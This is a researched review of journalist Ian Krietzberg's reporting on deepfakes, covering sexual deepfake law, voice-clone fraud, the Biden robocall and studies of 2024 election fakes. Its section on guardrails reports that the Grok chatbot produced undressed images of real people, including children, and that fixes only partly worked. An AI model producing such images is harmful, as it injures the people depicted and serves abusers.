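# Ian Krietzberg's reporting on deepfakes, AI misinformation and the 2024 elections

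## Who Krietzberg is and how he covered synthetic media

Ian Krietzberg is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence. Between early 2024 and early 2025, he published a small body of work on synthetic media, meaning pictures, video and sound that a computer generates or alters. He wrote about sexual images of people who never agreed to them, faked messages from politicians, and fraudsters who imitate someone else's face or voice. He published this work first at TheStreet, a financial news site, and then at The Deep View, a daily newsletter about AI.

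Most of Krietzberg's coverage of synthetic media dates from 2024. He gave one reason in a TheStreet feature that survives as the Blue Mountain Eagle's *Cybersecurity expert says the next generation of identity theft is here* (2024). He wrote that ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of 2022, had made AI cheap enough for anyone to use and had started a race among technology companies to release stronger models. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, similarly notes that generative AI platforms had been on the market for little more than a year when the 2024 election cycle began.

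The other reason was the US presidential election due in November. In January the World Economic Forum had ranked misinformation (false or misleading content) and disinformation (the same, spread with intent to deceive) as the most severe short-term risk facing the world. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) told reporters that experts agreed 2024 would be the year of AI-driven deepfakes. Others were skeptical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which recalls the Forum's warning, comes from writers who had earlier predicted that AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse.

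### Career and stated method

Krietzberg joined TheStreet in April 2023. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, described his beat there as AI companies, safety, regulation and ethics, with Elon Musk's companies as an offshoot. He left in May 2024 for The Deep View, a newsletter he edited until May 2025, and also hosted a podcast of long interviews for it. The newsletter's archive shows his byline on issues from four consecutive working days, 30 January to 4 February 2025. The Deep View advertised itself as a five-minute read with more than 450,000 readers.

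Krietzberg was then hired by Puck, a subscription news company that covers Wall Street, Washington, Silicon Valley and Hollywood. Roush (2025) reported the hire that July in *Puck hires Krietzberg to cover artificial intelligence*. He writes Puck's twice-weekly AI newsletter, The Hidden Layer, where Puck describes his subject as the business of AI. The deepfake pieces discussed here all come from his two earlier jobs.

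On his own page, Krietzberg describes himself as "devoted to sussing out what's real in a world of synthetic hype". Roush (2026) relayed his interview with Talking Points, a JSA+Partners newsletter, in *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism*. Krietzberg said he asks whether any evidence supports a claim about AI, and "the conversation can start and stop there". His interviewers added that he often turns to academics who have studied the questions for decades. He does not let AI summarise documents or filter his inbox, because he has "paranoid trust issues" with any tool that takes him away from a primary source.

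Krietzberg wrote that description of himself two years after most of the deepfake pieces, but some of the earlier work fits it. In March 2024 Gladstone AI published a report of nearly 300 pages on the "catastrophic" risks of AI, for which the US State Department had paid $250,000. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, asked David Bader about it. Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw both a lot of hype and a lot of real threats. Krietzberg was still drawing on academics later, and one of the Puck articles that Krietzberg (2025) circulated on Bluesky has professors describing what AI has done to their classrooms. The deepfake features rely rather less on academics, as their lists of interviewees show.

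### What a deepfake is and how the copying works

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. In the Blue Mountain Eagle feature, Krietzberg defined it more loosely as "a synthetic representation of a person's likeness" and gave the example of Mark Hamill's return as a young Luke Skywalker in *The Mandalorian*. His definition also covers digital effects that a film studio makes with the actor's full consent. The narrower definition fits the harms he went on to describe, but it leaves out what CIVICUS and others call cheapfakes, which are deceptive material made without AI, such as real footage that has been slowed down or given a false caption. CIVICUS warns that cheapfakes damage public information just as deepfakes do.

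One way to copy a face is the classic face swap. The maker gathers many pictures of both the person in the original footage and the person being impersonated. A neural network learns to reduce any face to a short list of numbers that captures pose, expression and lighting. Two more networks, one for each person, learn to rebuild that person's face from such numbers. The maker then runs the original footage through the first network and feeds the resulting numbers to the network trained on the person being impersonated. This produces the second person's face with the first person's expression, which the software pastes back into the video frame by frame.

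CIVICUS traces the technology to experiments with computer-generated imagery in the 1990s and says it advanced faster in the 2010s because of larger datasets, better deep learning and more computing power. One landmark was Ian Goodfellow's generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The first produces pictures, and the second classifies pictures as generated or real. Each time the second detects a fake, the result is used to improve the first.

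Most of the image generators that spread after 2022 work differently. During training, software adds random noise to millions of captioned pictures, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a typed description. To depict a famous person, the user may need to type only a name, since the training pictures probably included many photographs of that person. For a private person, the user supplies a few photographs.

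Krietzberg's other February feature, *Deepfake porn* (Hermiston Herald, 2024), cites Samantha Cole's early reporting for Motherboard, from a time when making a fake celebrity video took anywhere from a few hours to a few days. By 2024, a user with an image generator could produce an explicit picture of almost anyone very quickly.

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. According to Security Blogs' *AI Voice Scams*, somebody feeds recordings of the target to a cloning tool, which picks up the pitch, rhythm, accent, pronunciation and emotional delivery and can then produce sentences the target never spoke. Recordings are usually easy to find. Police in Hong Kong told reporters that the fraudsters in a $25 million theft, which Krietzberg covered, took their targets' voices from YouTube, and Age UK's *AI scams* warns that a few photos and a snippet of speech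 from social media are enough for an impersonation. Voice clones have kept improving since he wrote. In an article that Fortune carried in December 2025, the researcher Siwei Lyu argued that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold".

One type of defence authenticates genuine files through content provenance, meaning technical records attached to a file that show where it came from and how it was edited. A camera or editing program writes the record and adds a digital signature, which lets platforms detect later tampering. Fortune reported in May 2024 that TikTok would use one such system, Adobe's Content Credentials, to label AI-generated posts automatically. However, anyone can remove the record, for instance by taking a screenshot, and a missing record isn't proof either way, because most genuine files have never had one.

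### Three harms with one technology

Krietzberg's fraud feature lists several incidents together. A Hong Kong finance worker paid out the $25 million after a video call with colleagues who were all fake. Explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on X. In a robocall (an automated phone call that plays a message to many people), an imitation Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. In January 2023, a mother heard what she took for her daughter's screams on the phone, along with a demand for $1 million, while the girl was safe in bed.

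All of these are made with the same kinds of tools, but they cause harm in different ways, and we can learn little about one from evidence about another. A nonconsensual sexual deepfake is a sexually explicit AI-made image or video of a real person who did not agree to it. It hurts that person even if every viewer knows it is fake, so exposing the forgery undoes little of the damage. This is also by far the most common kind of deepfake. According to GIJN, misogyny and personal spite drive the overwhelming majority of deepfake traffic, and its purpose is to humiliate individual women. The fakes that most worried commentators in an election year were a small share of the total.

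A political deepfake affects an election only if people at least half believe it and then vote differently or stay at home, so counting deepfakes doesn't measure their effect. Theft by impersonation is much easier, because the forger only has to convince one person with access to money for the length of a phone call. It also tends to leave better evidence, since the victim knows how much was taken and often goes to the police.

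### The pieces

Both February 2024 features survive as copies in Oregon newspapers that syndicated TheStreet, and the dates below are when those copies ran. The newsletter dates are estimates based on news in each issue's greeting, such as Nvidia passing Microsoft in market value the day before.

- 3 February 2024, TheStreet: the Hermiston Herald feature on sexual deepfakes, which starts from the Swift images and asks lawyers and a security specialist what could be done.
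- 5 February 2024, TheStreet: the Blue Mountain Eagle feature on "identity hijacking", Lou Steinberg's term for recreating someone's digital likeness and misusing it for fraud.
- 20 March 2024, TheStreet: Krietzberg's interview with Bader, which concerns AI threats in general and is useful here mainly as a sample of his method.
- About 31 May 2024, The Deep View: *Deepfakes spiked more than 245% this year*, on figures from the company Sumsub, in an issue that also reports OpenAI's closure of five influence operations (coordinated, usually covert efforts to shape opinion through false or disguised accounts and content).
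- About 19 June 2024, The Deep View: *The world needs to be aware of the inherent risk of deepfakes*, on a warning from the US Department of Homeland Security.
- About 12 February 2025, The Deep View: *Study: Most people can't identify deepfakes*, on research into how well people spot fakes.

### What a feature can establish, and what a brief can

Krietzberg's features for TheStreet open with a news event, give background from other outlets' reporting, and then devote most of their space to people he interviewed. He comments briefly between the quotations. After repeating Cole's warning that the world was on the verge of trivially easy fake video, for example, he adds, "That world is here."

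For the piece on sexual deepfakes, he spoke to Syracuse University professors Nina Brown and Shubha Ghosh, entertainment lawyer Elizabeth Moody, and Lisa Plaggemier, who runs the National Cybersecurity Alliance. For the fraud feature, he interviewed only Steinberg, the founder of the cyber research firm CTM Insights. They are sensible sources on law and security, but none of them offers a measurement of how often deepfakes occur or how many people they fool. The features are therefore good records of informed opinion at the time and of a legal position that readers can check against the statutes.

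The format also does not settle disagreements. Plaggemier told Krietzberg that she did not know whether a technical solution to sexual deepfakes was possible. Within days, Steinberg described technical safeguards to him with some confidence, though for a wider class of fakes. Krietzberg mentions Plaggemier's view near the end of the Steinberg piece, without naming her, and does not choose between the two views.

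Krietzberg's standard of evidence is most vulnerable in his background passages, and in one case he failed to meet it. In the fraud feature, he wrote that a self-described "comedy AI" had consumed all of George Carlin's specials and then published a new hour of material in the dead comedian's voice. Ten days earlier, Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, had given reasons to doubt that an AI wrote it. The podcast behind the special had used the same premise since early 2022, before any language model could write a well-crafted joke, and the routine's structure was far beyond anything he had seen from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Following lawsuit, rep admits “AI” George Carlin was human-written* reports that a representative for the show conceded this after Carlin's estate sued. The phrase "self-described" shows some caution, but Krietzberg still repeated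 as fact a claim that made the technology look more capable, which is the kind of claim his question about evidence is meant to catch.

The Deep View's briefs are shorter and more derivative by design. Each one summarises a study or an event and adds a comment marked as the writer's own, so readers can tell the reporting from the opinion. Krietzberg signed the February 2025 greeting as editor-in-chief. The greetings in the two 2024 issues are unsigned, so it is safer to treat them as the newsletter's work than as his opinion.

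A brief can show that a finding was in circulation and what its publisher said it meant. Beyond that, it is only as reliable as its source. The 245 per cent rise calls for caution partly because Sumsub sells protection against deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Sumsub puts numbers to deepfakes preceding elections* notes that the company had launched a deepfake detection tool the year before. The figure may still be right, but a percentage rise doesn't give the starting number, and a security firm's detections can rise because there are more fakes, because it has more customers, or because its detector has improved. The February 2025 headline that most people cannot identify deepfakes also calls for caution, because the result depends on which fakes the researchers showed participants and whether the participants knew to look for them.

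## Sexual deepfakes and the search for a remedy

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread on X, Instagram, Facebook and Reddit. According to The Conversation, one drew 47 million views in 17 hours. Krietzberg's Hermiston Herald article, which ran about a week later, repeats a finding by the technology site 404 Media that the images came from Designer, Microsoft's AI image generator. Microsoft then said it had strengthened its safety systems and closed the loopholes that had let users make them.

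Krietzberg's central claim is that the incident was "a symptom of a much wider, much older problem". He traces the problem back more than six years to Cole's reporting for Motherboard, when Swift was already a target, along with the actors Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson and Aubrey Plaza. To show how widespread it is, he cites a New Jersey high school where students used image generators in 2023 to make and spread pornographic pictures of more than 30 female classmates.

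He also mentions a Stanford investigation that found hundreds of examples of child sexual abuse material in an open dataset used to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. The finding doesn't explain what happened in New Jersey. A generator can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of teenagers with what it learned from adult pornography, so removing the illegal pictures from its training data would not by itself stop it from making new ones.

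Nina Brown, who studies media law at Syracuse, told Krietzberg that most women in sexual deepfakes lack the "star power" to make X or anyone else act. Neither of them compared how platforms treat famous and unknown victims, but Elliston Berry's case fits Brown's claim closely. Berry was 14 when an AI deepfake of her appeared on Snapchat. According to Senator Ted Cruz, the company refused for nearly a year to remove it (Fortune, 2025).

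Later sources also support the claim that the problem is widespread. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, cites a survey for UNICEF in which 1.2 million children across 11 countries reported being targets, a number presumably projected from a much smaller sample. Rosen (2025), in *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence*, considers survivors of abusive relationships, a group Krietzberg's article leaves out, uniquely vulnerable to such images.

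Krietzberg's article describes the situation in February 2024. The account of what later happened to its proposed remedies comes from other reporters. Several of the main events happened while he was at The Deep View or Puck, but none of his known deepfake pieces is about them.

### Whom a victim can sue

Krietzberg asked two lawyers what Swift could do in court. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse, said Swift could in theory sue the company and the people who shared the images for defamation, but thought the main practical problem would be "identifying the right set of defendants". Elizabeth Moody, who chairs the new media practice at an entertainment law firm, agreed that the images might be defamatory, because they were fake and looked real. That argument is weaker when pictures are openly shared as fakes, since defamation requires a false claim that somebody could believe.

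Moody also mentioned invasion of privacy, but she thought the right of publicity was a stronger basis than defamation. This right, which most states recognise but federal law does not, protects people against others who use their name or likeness for commercial gain. A singer whose image sells tickets has an obvious commercial interest to protect, but a student whose classmate shares her picture without profiting from it probably has a much weaker claim. Swift's best argument would therefore do little for the victims Brown was worried about. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a broader rule under consideration in Congress, a bill that would make platforms remove AI deepfakes unless the person shown had licensed them.

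Moody saw almost no point in looking for the people who made the Swift images. That may be right for anonymous strangers online, but a victim at a school often knows who did it. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that lawsuits have so far mostly targeted the people who created and shared such images. In one exception, a 17-year-old from New Jersey has sued over Clothoff, a tool that she says a classmate used in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a nude.

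Moody advised suing the companies behind the models, as the New York Times and the Authors Guild had done over copyright. She acknowledged that the courts had not settled whether those companies were liable. Much depends on Section 230, the US law that bars courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This shields companies from most liability for what their users post, so X could rely on it for pictures its users had uploaded.

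It is less clear whether Section 230 protects a company whose software makes the picture. A developer can argue that the user provided the content by typing the request, which the software only carried out. The victim can reply that the company's model produced the entire image from a few typed words. The statute's wording gives the victim some support, because it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of it. Krietzberg reported that the courts had not yet decided whether or how Section 230 applies to generative AI.

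Even if that argument succeeded, the victim would still have to prove defamation or some other wrong by the company. Moody's preferred claim faces a further complication because Section 230 exempts intellectual property law, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property. The same lawsuit could therefore get past Section 230 in one part of the country and fail in another.

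Krietzberg's article also cites polling by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) in which 93 per cent of US voters surveyed were concerned that AI could create deepfake child pornography, and 63 per cent said that the creators of the models involved should be liable. Krietzberg credits the polling to AIPI itself and names no firm that did the interviews, though AIPI had commissioned YouGov for an earlier survey. He also doesn't mention that AIPI is an advocacy group, which says it uses polls to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

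AIPI's other polls from those months suggest that the 63 per cent depends heavily on wording. In AIPI's *Poll* of 13 December 2023, 53 per cent of respondents wanted Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, held liable when its model generated fake pornography of real people. Another 26 per cent blamed only the people who made the images. Six weeks later, just after the Swift images spread, AIPI's *Poll* of 975 voters found 87 per cent support for liability. But that question was about companies "creating AI models for deepfake porn", which many people would take to mean models built for the purpose. A majority favoured some liability each time, but the polls don't show how many people would apply it to a general-purpose image generator.

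### What Congress did

When Krietzberg wrote, no federal law prohibited making or sharing a nonconsensual sexual deepfake. He listed Texas, New York, Minnesota, Virginia, Georgia and Hawaii among the states that had passed laws against these deepfakes, and noted that some of the laws covered only sharing. Most states also had laws against revenge pornography, but Brown thought most of those laws would not cover deepfakes. She wanted Congress to deter and punish both those who make the images and those who spread them.

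Lisa Plaggemier of the National Cybersecurity Alliance did not expect useful regulation soon. She said Congress was still struggling with social media, and any law would have to draw a line between common decency and censorship. She also pointed to the influence of lobbying. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon spent a combined $69 million lobbying Congress in 2022, according to the article.

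Congress moved somewhat faster than she feared. On 19 May 2025, about fifteen months after the article, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. Biometric Update describes it as the first federal statute aimed directly at people who post intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Criminal penalties for publishing such images took effect at once. Platforms had a year to set up a reporting system, and must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid notice. They must also take steps to delete duplicates.

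The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal rule. When the one-year period ended in May 2026, it sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) carried the agency's advice to victims, including a web address for reporting any platform that misses the deadline.

This is the most direct answer so far to Brown's complaint about star power. A girl in Berry's position now has a legal right to removal and a federal agency to complain to. But the Swift image reached 47 million views in 17 hours, and a platform could have left it up for another day and still met the 48-hour deadline. The victim also has to find the image before she can report it. The Act punishes publishing an image but not creating it, a gap Krietzberg had noticed in some state laws. While the bill was a draft, Indicator objected that it did not address the core problem.

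The DEFIANCE Act, which Brown praised by name, has done less well. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced it within days of the Swift images, and Brown told Krietzberg that "maybe we owe Taylor Swift thanks". The sponsors' summary, Office of Senator Durbin's *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), presents the bill as a way to hold accountable those responsible for the spread of sexual deepfakes. It relies on civil lawsuits instead of prosecution. The Senate passed it unanimously in July 2024, as Office of Senator Angus King's *King Bill Fighting Online “Deep Fakes” Passes Senate Unanimously* (2024) records, but it did not become law. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, and the Senate passed the new version on 13 January 2026.

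The House had still not voted on the bill by 2 December 2026, according to *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* on Semblen, a site that tracks the positions of members of Congress. The page lists eight members in support, none against and 525 with no recorded view. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) describes a visit in November by Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. According to Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, the bill will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before Congress adjourns.

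The bill would solve some of the problems raised by the lawyers in Krietzberg's reporting. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the image, anyone who requested and received it, and anyone who kept it to share. She would not need to show that they profited. A label saying the image is fake would not be a defence, which removes the main weakness of a defamation claim. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She would have ten years to sue and could do so under a pseudonym.

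The bill would not solve Ghosh's problem, because the victim would still have to find out who was responsible. Aikey (2026), in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, also writes that survivors may have difficulty using it. The bill does not make platforms liable, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. Supporters see this as a strength, since platforms would have no new reason to delete lawful posts. But in 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that the earlier version could still bring a flood of lawsuits against platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes.

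### Guardrails and bans on the tools

Plaggemier accepted that guardrails in the image generators might prevent some of the abuse, but she told Krietzberg that companies had no financial incentive to add them and that, without regulation, nothing required them to. Moody, who was a little more hopeful, thought an attack on someone as popular as Swift might give large technology companies a "good business reason" to act. Microsoft's quick repair of Designer suggests bad publicity can have that effect.

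At the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied with requests on X to show real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed. According to Techdirt, a blog openly critical of Musk, he joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini. He later said that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported that the Senate voted on the DEFIANCE Act in January, during the uproar over these images.

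X said that month that it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, but they did not fully work. A later KQED programme cites an NBC News report that Grok was still producing deepfake pornography of real women, and adds that many other models have no such guardrails. Events have supported Plaggemier's scepticism more than Moody's hope. Microsoft and X both responded to publicity, but only after the images had spread.

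The affair also brought Moody's question about developers closer to an answer. By July 2026, several people were suing xAI, arguing that it should be liable for the images, and xAI was suing a user. Musk controls both the generator and the network where its pictures appeared, which makes it harder to separate the company that made the content from the one that hosted it.

Sexual deepfakes come from "nudify" sites as well as general-purpose chatbots. These sites are built to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, often for a fee, and their owners have no interest in guardrails. In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 such sites under laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography and under California's Unfair Competition Law. One site had advertised itself as a way to get nude pictures of a woman without wasting time on dates.

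The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reports that the sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, says in the article that victims rarely bring such cases themselves because the images carry no mark showing which site produced them. A public prosecutor can sue over the service as a whole without tracing any particular image.

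The results are real but modest. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), ten sites had closed by June 2025. One company, Briver LLC, had accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000. By February 2026 Chiu had sued the operators of 22 nudify services, and Mantzarlis observed that the industry was still making money.

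Some governments have gone further and banned the tools. Minnesota, which Krietzberg had already listed among the states with a deepfake law, has since passed a law banning nudification technology, and xAI has sued to block it. Techdirt founder Mike Masnick has no sympathy for nudify apps but argues that the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. Plaggemier had described to Krietzberg much the same difficulty of deciding where to draw the line between decency and censorship.

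The European Union's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The National Law Review reports that legislators added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July, and that it also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban is too recent for anyone to know how well it works against sites whose operators are hard to find.

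### Parents and schools

Plaggemier doubted that law or technology would help soon, so she put the most emphasis on education. She worried less about Swift, who could get professional help, than about "your average 13-year-old in middle school". She said that parents should monitor what their children do online and learn to use the parental controls on their apps, and that teachers and students should understand the damage these images do. Education was also the remedy closest to her own work, since the National Cybersecurity Alliance runs public awareness campaigns.

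Education makes the most sense for cases like the one in New Jersey, where teenagers made the images and may not have understood the consequences. A school can reach them before they make an image, whereas removal notices and lawsuits come afterward. But neither Plaggemier nor Krietzberg offered evidence that such lessons change what teenagers do, and parental controls on a girl's own phone cannot stop a classmate from using a photograph of her. Teaching people to recognise fakes, or having cameras sign authentic pictures, would help her even less, because the image can hurt her even if everyone knows it is fake.

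## Election deepfakes: the warnings and what happened

The day before the 2024 presidential election, Krietzberg reviewed the year's political deepfakes and called a January robocall "perhaps the starkest example" of what the technology could do. The robocall is also one of the best documented, because it led to a federal fine, a criminal trial and a civil lawsuit.

### The New Hampshire robocall

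On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and urged them to "save your vote for the November election". The call falsely implied that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November.

The man behind it was Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers. Kramer said he acted alone. He wrote the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). The magician told reporters that making it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact.

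Kramer also had the caller ID show the number of a prominent local political operative who was not involved. According to the FCC (2024), the federal agency that regulates US phone networks, Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used Life Corp. to transmit the calls through Lingo Telecom.

Lingo should have caught the false number. Under the STIR/SHAKEN system, the phone company where a call originates attaches a digital certificate and rates how sure it is that the caller has the right to use the number shown. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating, which made other companies less likely to treat them as suspicious. Perkins Coie's *FCC Fines Telecom That Transmitted AI-Generated Deepfake Robocalls Impersonating President Biden* (2024) explains that Lingo had relied on Life Corp.'s assurances and on the companies' 16 years of doing business together.

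In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent. The Act arguably covered Kramer's call already because it was a recording, so the ruling matters most for software that can hold a conversation.

The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May 2024 and adopted it that September, under a law against falsifying caller ID. The fine did not depend on his use of AI, so the FCC could have fined him the same amount if he had hired a human impersonator. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay. Lingo agreed in August to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

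A grand jury also indicted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanor, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). At his trial in June 2025, he faced 11 counts of each. He admitted organising the call but said he had meant it as a warning about unregulated AI, and called it his "one good deed this year". The jury acquitted him on every count.

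The acquittal probably had more to do with that year's unusual primary than with deepfakes. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar, and Biden had not campaigned there or put his name on the ballot. The defence argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll to which the voter suppression law did not apply. It also argued that Kramer could not have impersonated a candidate, because Biden wasn't a declared one and the message never gave his name. Neither argument would help someone who did the same before an ordinary election.

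Kramer did lose a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. He never appeared, and a federal court entered a default judgment against him under the Voting Rights Act, the telephone law and two state laws, according to the League. The court awarded the voters damages and permanently barred Kramer from running deceptive robocalls of this kind anywhere in the country. The League reported separately that two of the companies settled by accepting that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

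Nobody has shown how many people stayed at home because of the call. Kramer said that it suppressed no votes, since Biden won easily as a write-in candidate (Fortune (2024)), but a candidate can win easily and still lose some votes to a hoax. In their review of election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the trick worked only on people who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote, which is a better reason to doubt that it kept people at home.

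### Two newsletters, five months apart

Krietzberg made his clearest forecast in The Deep View on 31 May 2024, writing that AI's effect on that year's elections "will likely be profoundly negative" and was already being felt. The greeting is unsigned, but his name closes the issue, so it is fair to treat the forecast as his.

His evidence for it came from Sumsub, a company that verifies people's identities for other businesses. Sumsub had found 245 per cent more deepfakes worldwide in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, and 303 per cent more in the United States. The company also reported "noticeable growth" in countries with elections that year.

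The same issue covered a report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence operations in three months. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and one belonged to Stoic, an Israeli company. All had used ChatGPT to produce material for social media or websites, most of it about geopolitics. Krietzberg welcomed the report but wrote that he kept imagining how things would be if OpenAI had not created the "whack-a-mole problem".

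Krietzberg is right that OpenAI was policing misuse of its own product, although Russia and China had run such operations long before ChatGPT existed. But the report counts somewhat against his forecast. OpenAI found that none of the five operations appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience through its services, and he reported this finding. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the issue contained no other evidence about whether AI propaganda was reaching anyone.

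Five months later, on 4 November, Krietzberg wrote in *Cybersecurity expert* that the threat was "no longer looming" because it had arrived. Much of this issue concerns personal fraud and the need to verify everything, but it also includes several warnings about the vote. Citing NBC News, he wrote that the US Justice Department had confirmed that Russia, China and Iran were using generative AI to spread election disinformation in the United States.

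He also cited an ABC News interview in which Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state, said his main concern for Election Day was problems that officials had not yet faced, particularly generative AI. Fontes had been training election officials with hypothetical scenarios. In an example of this kind of scenario, voters receive a burst of fake emails, news alerts and posts tailored to their area, saying that the local polling place has closed or that an attack has forced officials to move the vote to another day.

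Giving voters false practical details, such as the wrong voting times, is a more plausible threat than a deepfake that changes their minds about a candidate. The sender only has to mislead people for a few hours, and a correction may come too late. But text is enough for this, and dishonest campaigners could do it before AI. AI makes it easier to write a different version for every neighbourhood.

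### What a verification firm can count

The November issue also quotes AU10TIX, another identity verification firm, which found a tenfold increase in "fraudulent social media attacks" in the third quarter of 2024, notably in the run-up to the election. Like Sumsub's percentages, this figure came without a starting number. A 245 per cent rise, for example, could mean an increase from 20 fakes a year to 69, or from 20,000 to 69,000.

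A bigger problem is that these firms' customers are businesses that need to know whether a new user is a real person, so most of the fakes the firms catch are presumably attempts to get past an identity check. A bank can use such figures to see that it is facing more attacks, but they provide very little evidence of how many voters saw a fake video of a candidate, and none of whether anyone believed it.

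Sumsub's remark about countries with elections doesn't show that elections caused the growth. More than 60 countries, with over half the world's population, voted in 2024, according to the Munich Security Conference. If deepfake fraud was growing almost everywhere, it would have grown in most of those countries whether or not they were voting. Krietzberg says he asks whether any evidence supports a claim about AI. By that test his forecast was weak, because he supported a prediction about elections with figures that were probably about fraud.

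### State laws

Krietzberg, citing the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that dozens of states had passed or were in the process of passing laws to ban or regulate election deepfakes. This was accurate but made the rules sound stronger than they were. The American Prospect (2026) found that most of the state laws only require political actors to disclose that they used AI. Such a requirement can work on a campaign that buys television time under its own name, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service or someone sending out fake notices about polling places.

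Stricter laws face First Amendment challenges. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. Krietzberg's election-eve issue, published a month later, does not mention the ruling.

Congress had still not passed a law on the use of AI in elections after the November 2026 midterms, according to Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. The FCC proposed in 2024 that political communications disclose their use of AI, but Ramer reported that the agency showed signs of loosening its approach after Donald Trump won the presidency.

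### Testing the forecast

The forecast is hard to check because "profoundly negative" isn't tied to any measure. The most natural reading is that AI fakes would deceive enough voters to damage the elections. Researchers have since examined the fakes.

Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, collected 414 possible deepfakes from fact-checkers, news alerts and a database of political deepfakes. They removed any that had gone offline, fell outside May to December 2024 or came from outside the main social networks. That left 231 deepfakes about the US presidential election: 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. Trump appeared in 111 of them and Harris in 79.

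The researchers compared the publication dates with 21 major campaign events. They found no new deepfakes on most days, but 149 of the 231 appeared on six days in mid-August. They connect this surge with the Democratic National Convention and conclude that deepfakes tended to appear three or four days before big events. They concede that the pattern is weak, with a correlation of at most 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match.

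Even that may be too generous. The study dates the start of the convention to 21 August, but it opened on the 19th, so the fakes appeared closer to the event than the study reports. Musk's company xAI had also released a new version of Grok on 13 August that generated images of politicians with few restrictions. Since most of the collection is still images, the new tool may explain the surge better than the campaign calendar does.

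The study found no comparable rise before the debates that autumn. In the week before Election Day, when a last-minute fake would have been hardest to correct, it recorded no deepfakes aimed at figures from only one party. This is some evidence against the fears of early November, though the researchers warn that they may have missed fakes that were shared in private groups or that no fact-checker flagged.

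A small number of fakes can still reach many people. Views peaked at 79.9 million for material posted on 21 July, the day Biden left the race. Deepfakes posted in the week before a major event averaged 34,193 likes, about twice the average for the others. But the study did not measure belief or votes, and people also like posts because they are funny.

In a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and judged whether each was meant to deceive. They concluded that half of them, 39, were not. Some of these were satire, and in one case a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign, 19 seemed intended only to improve the campaign material.

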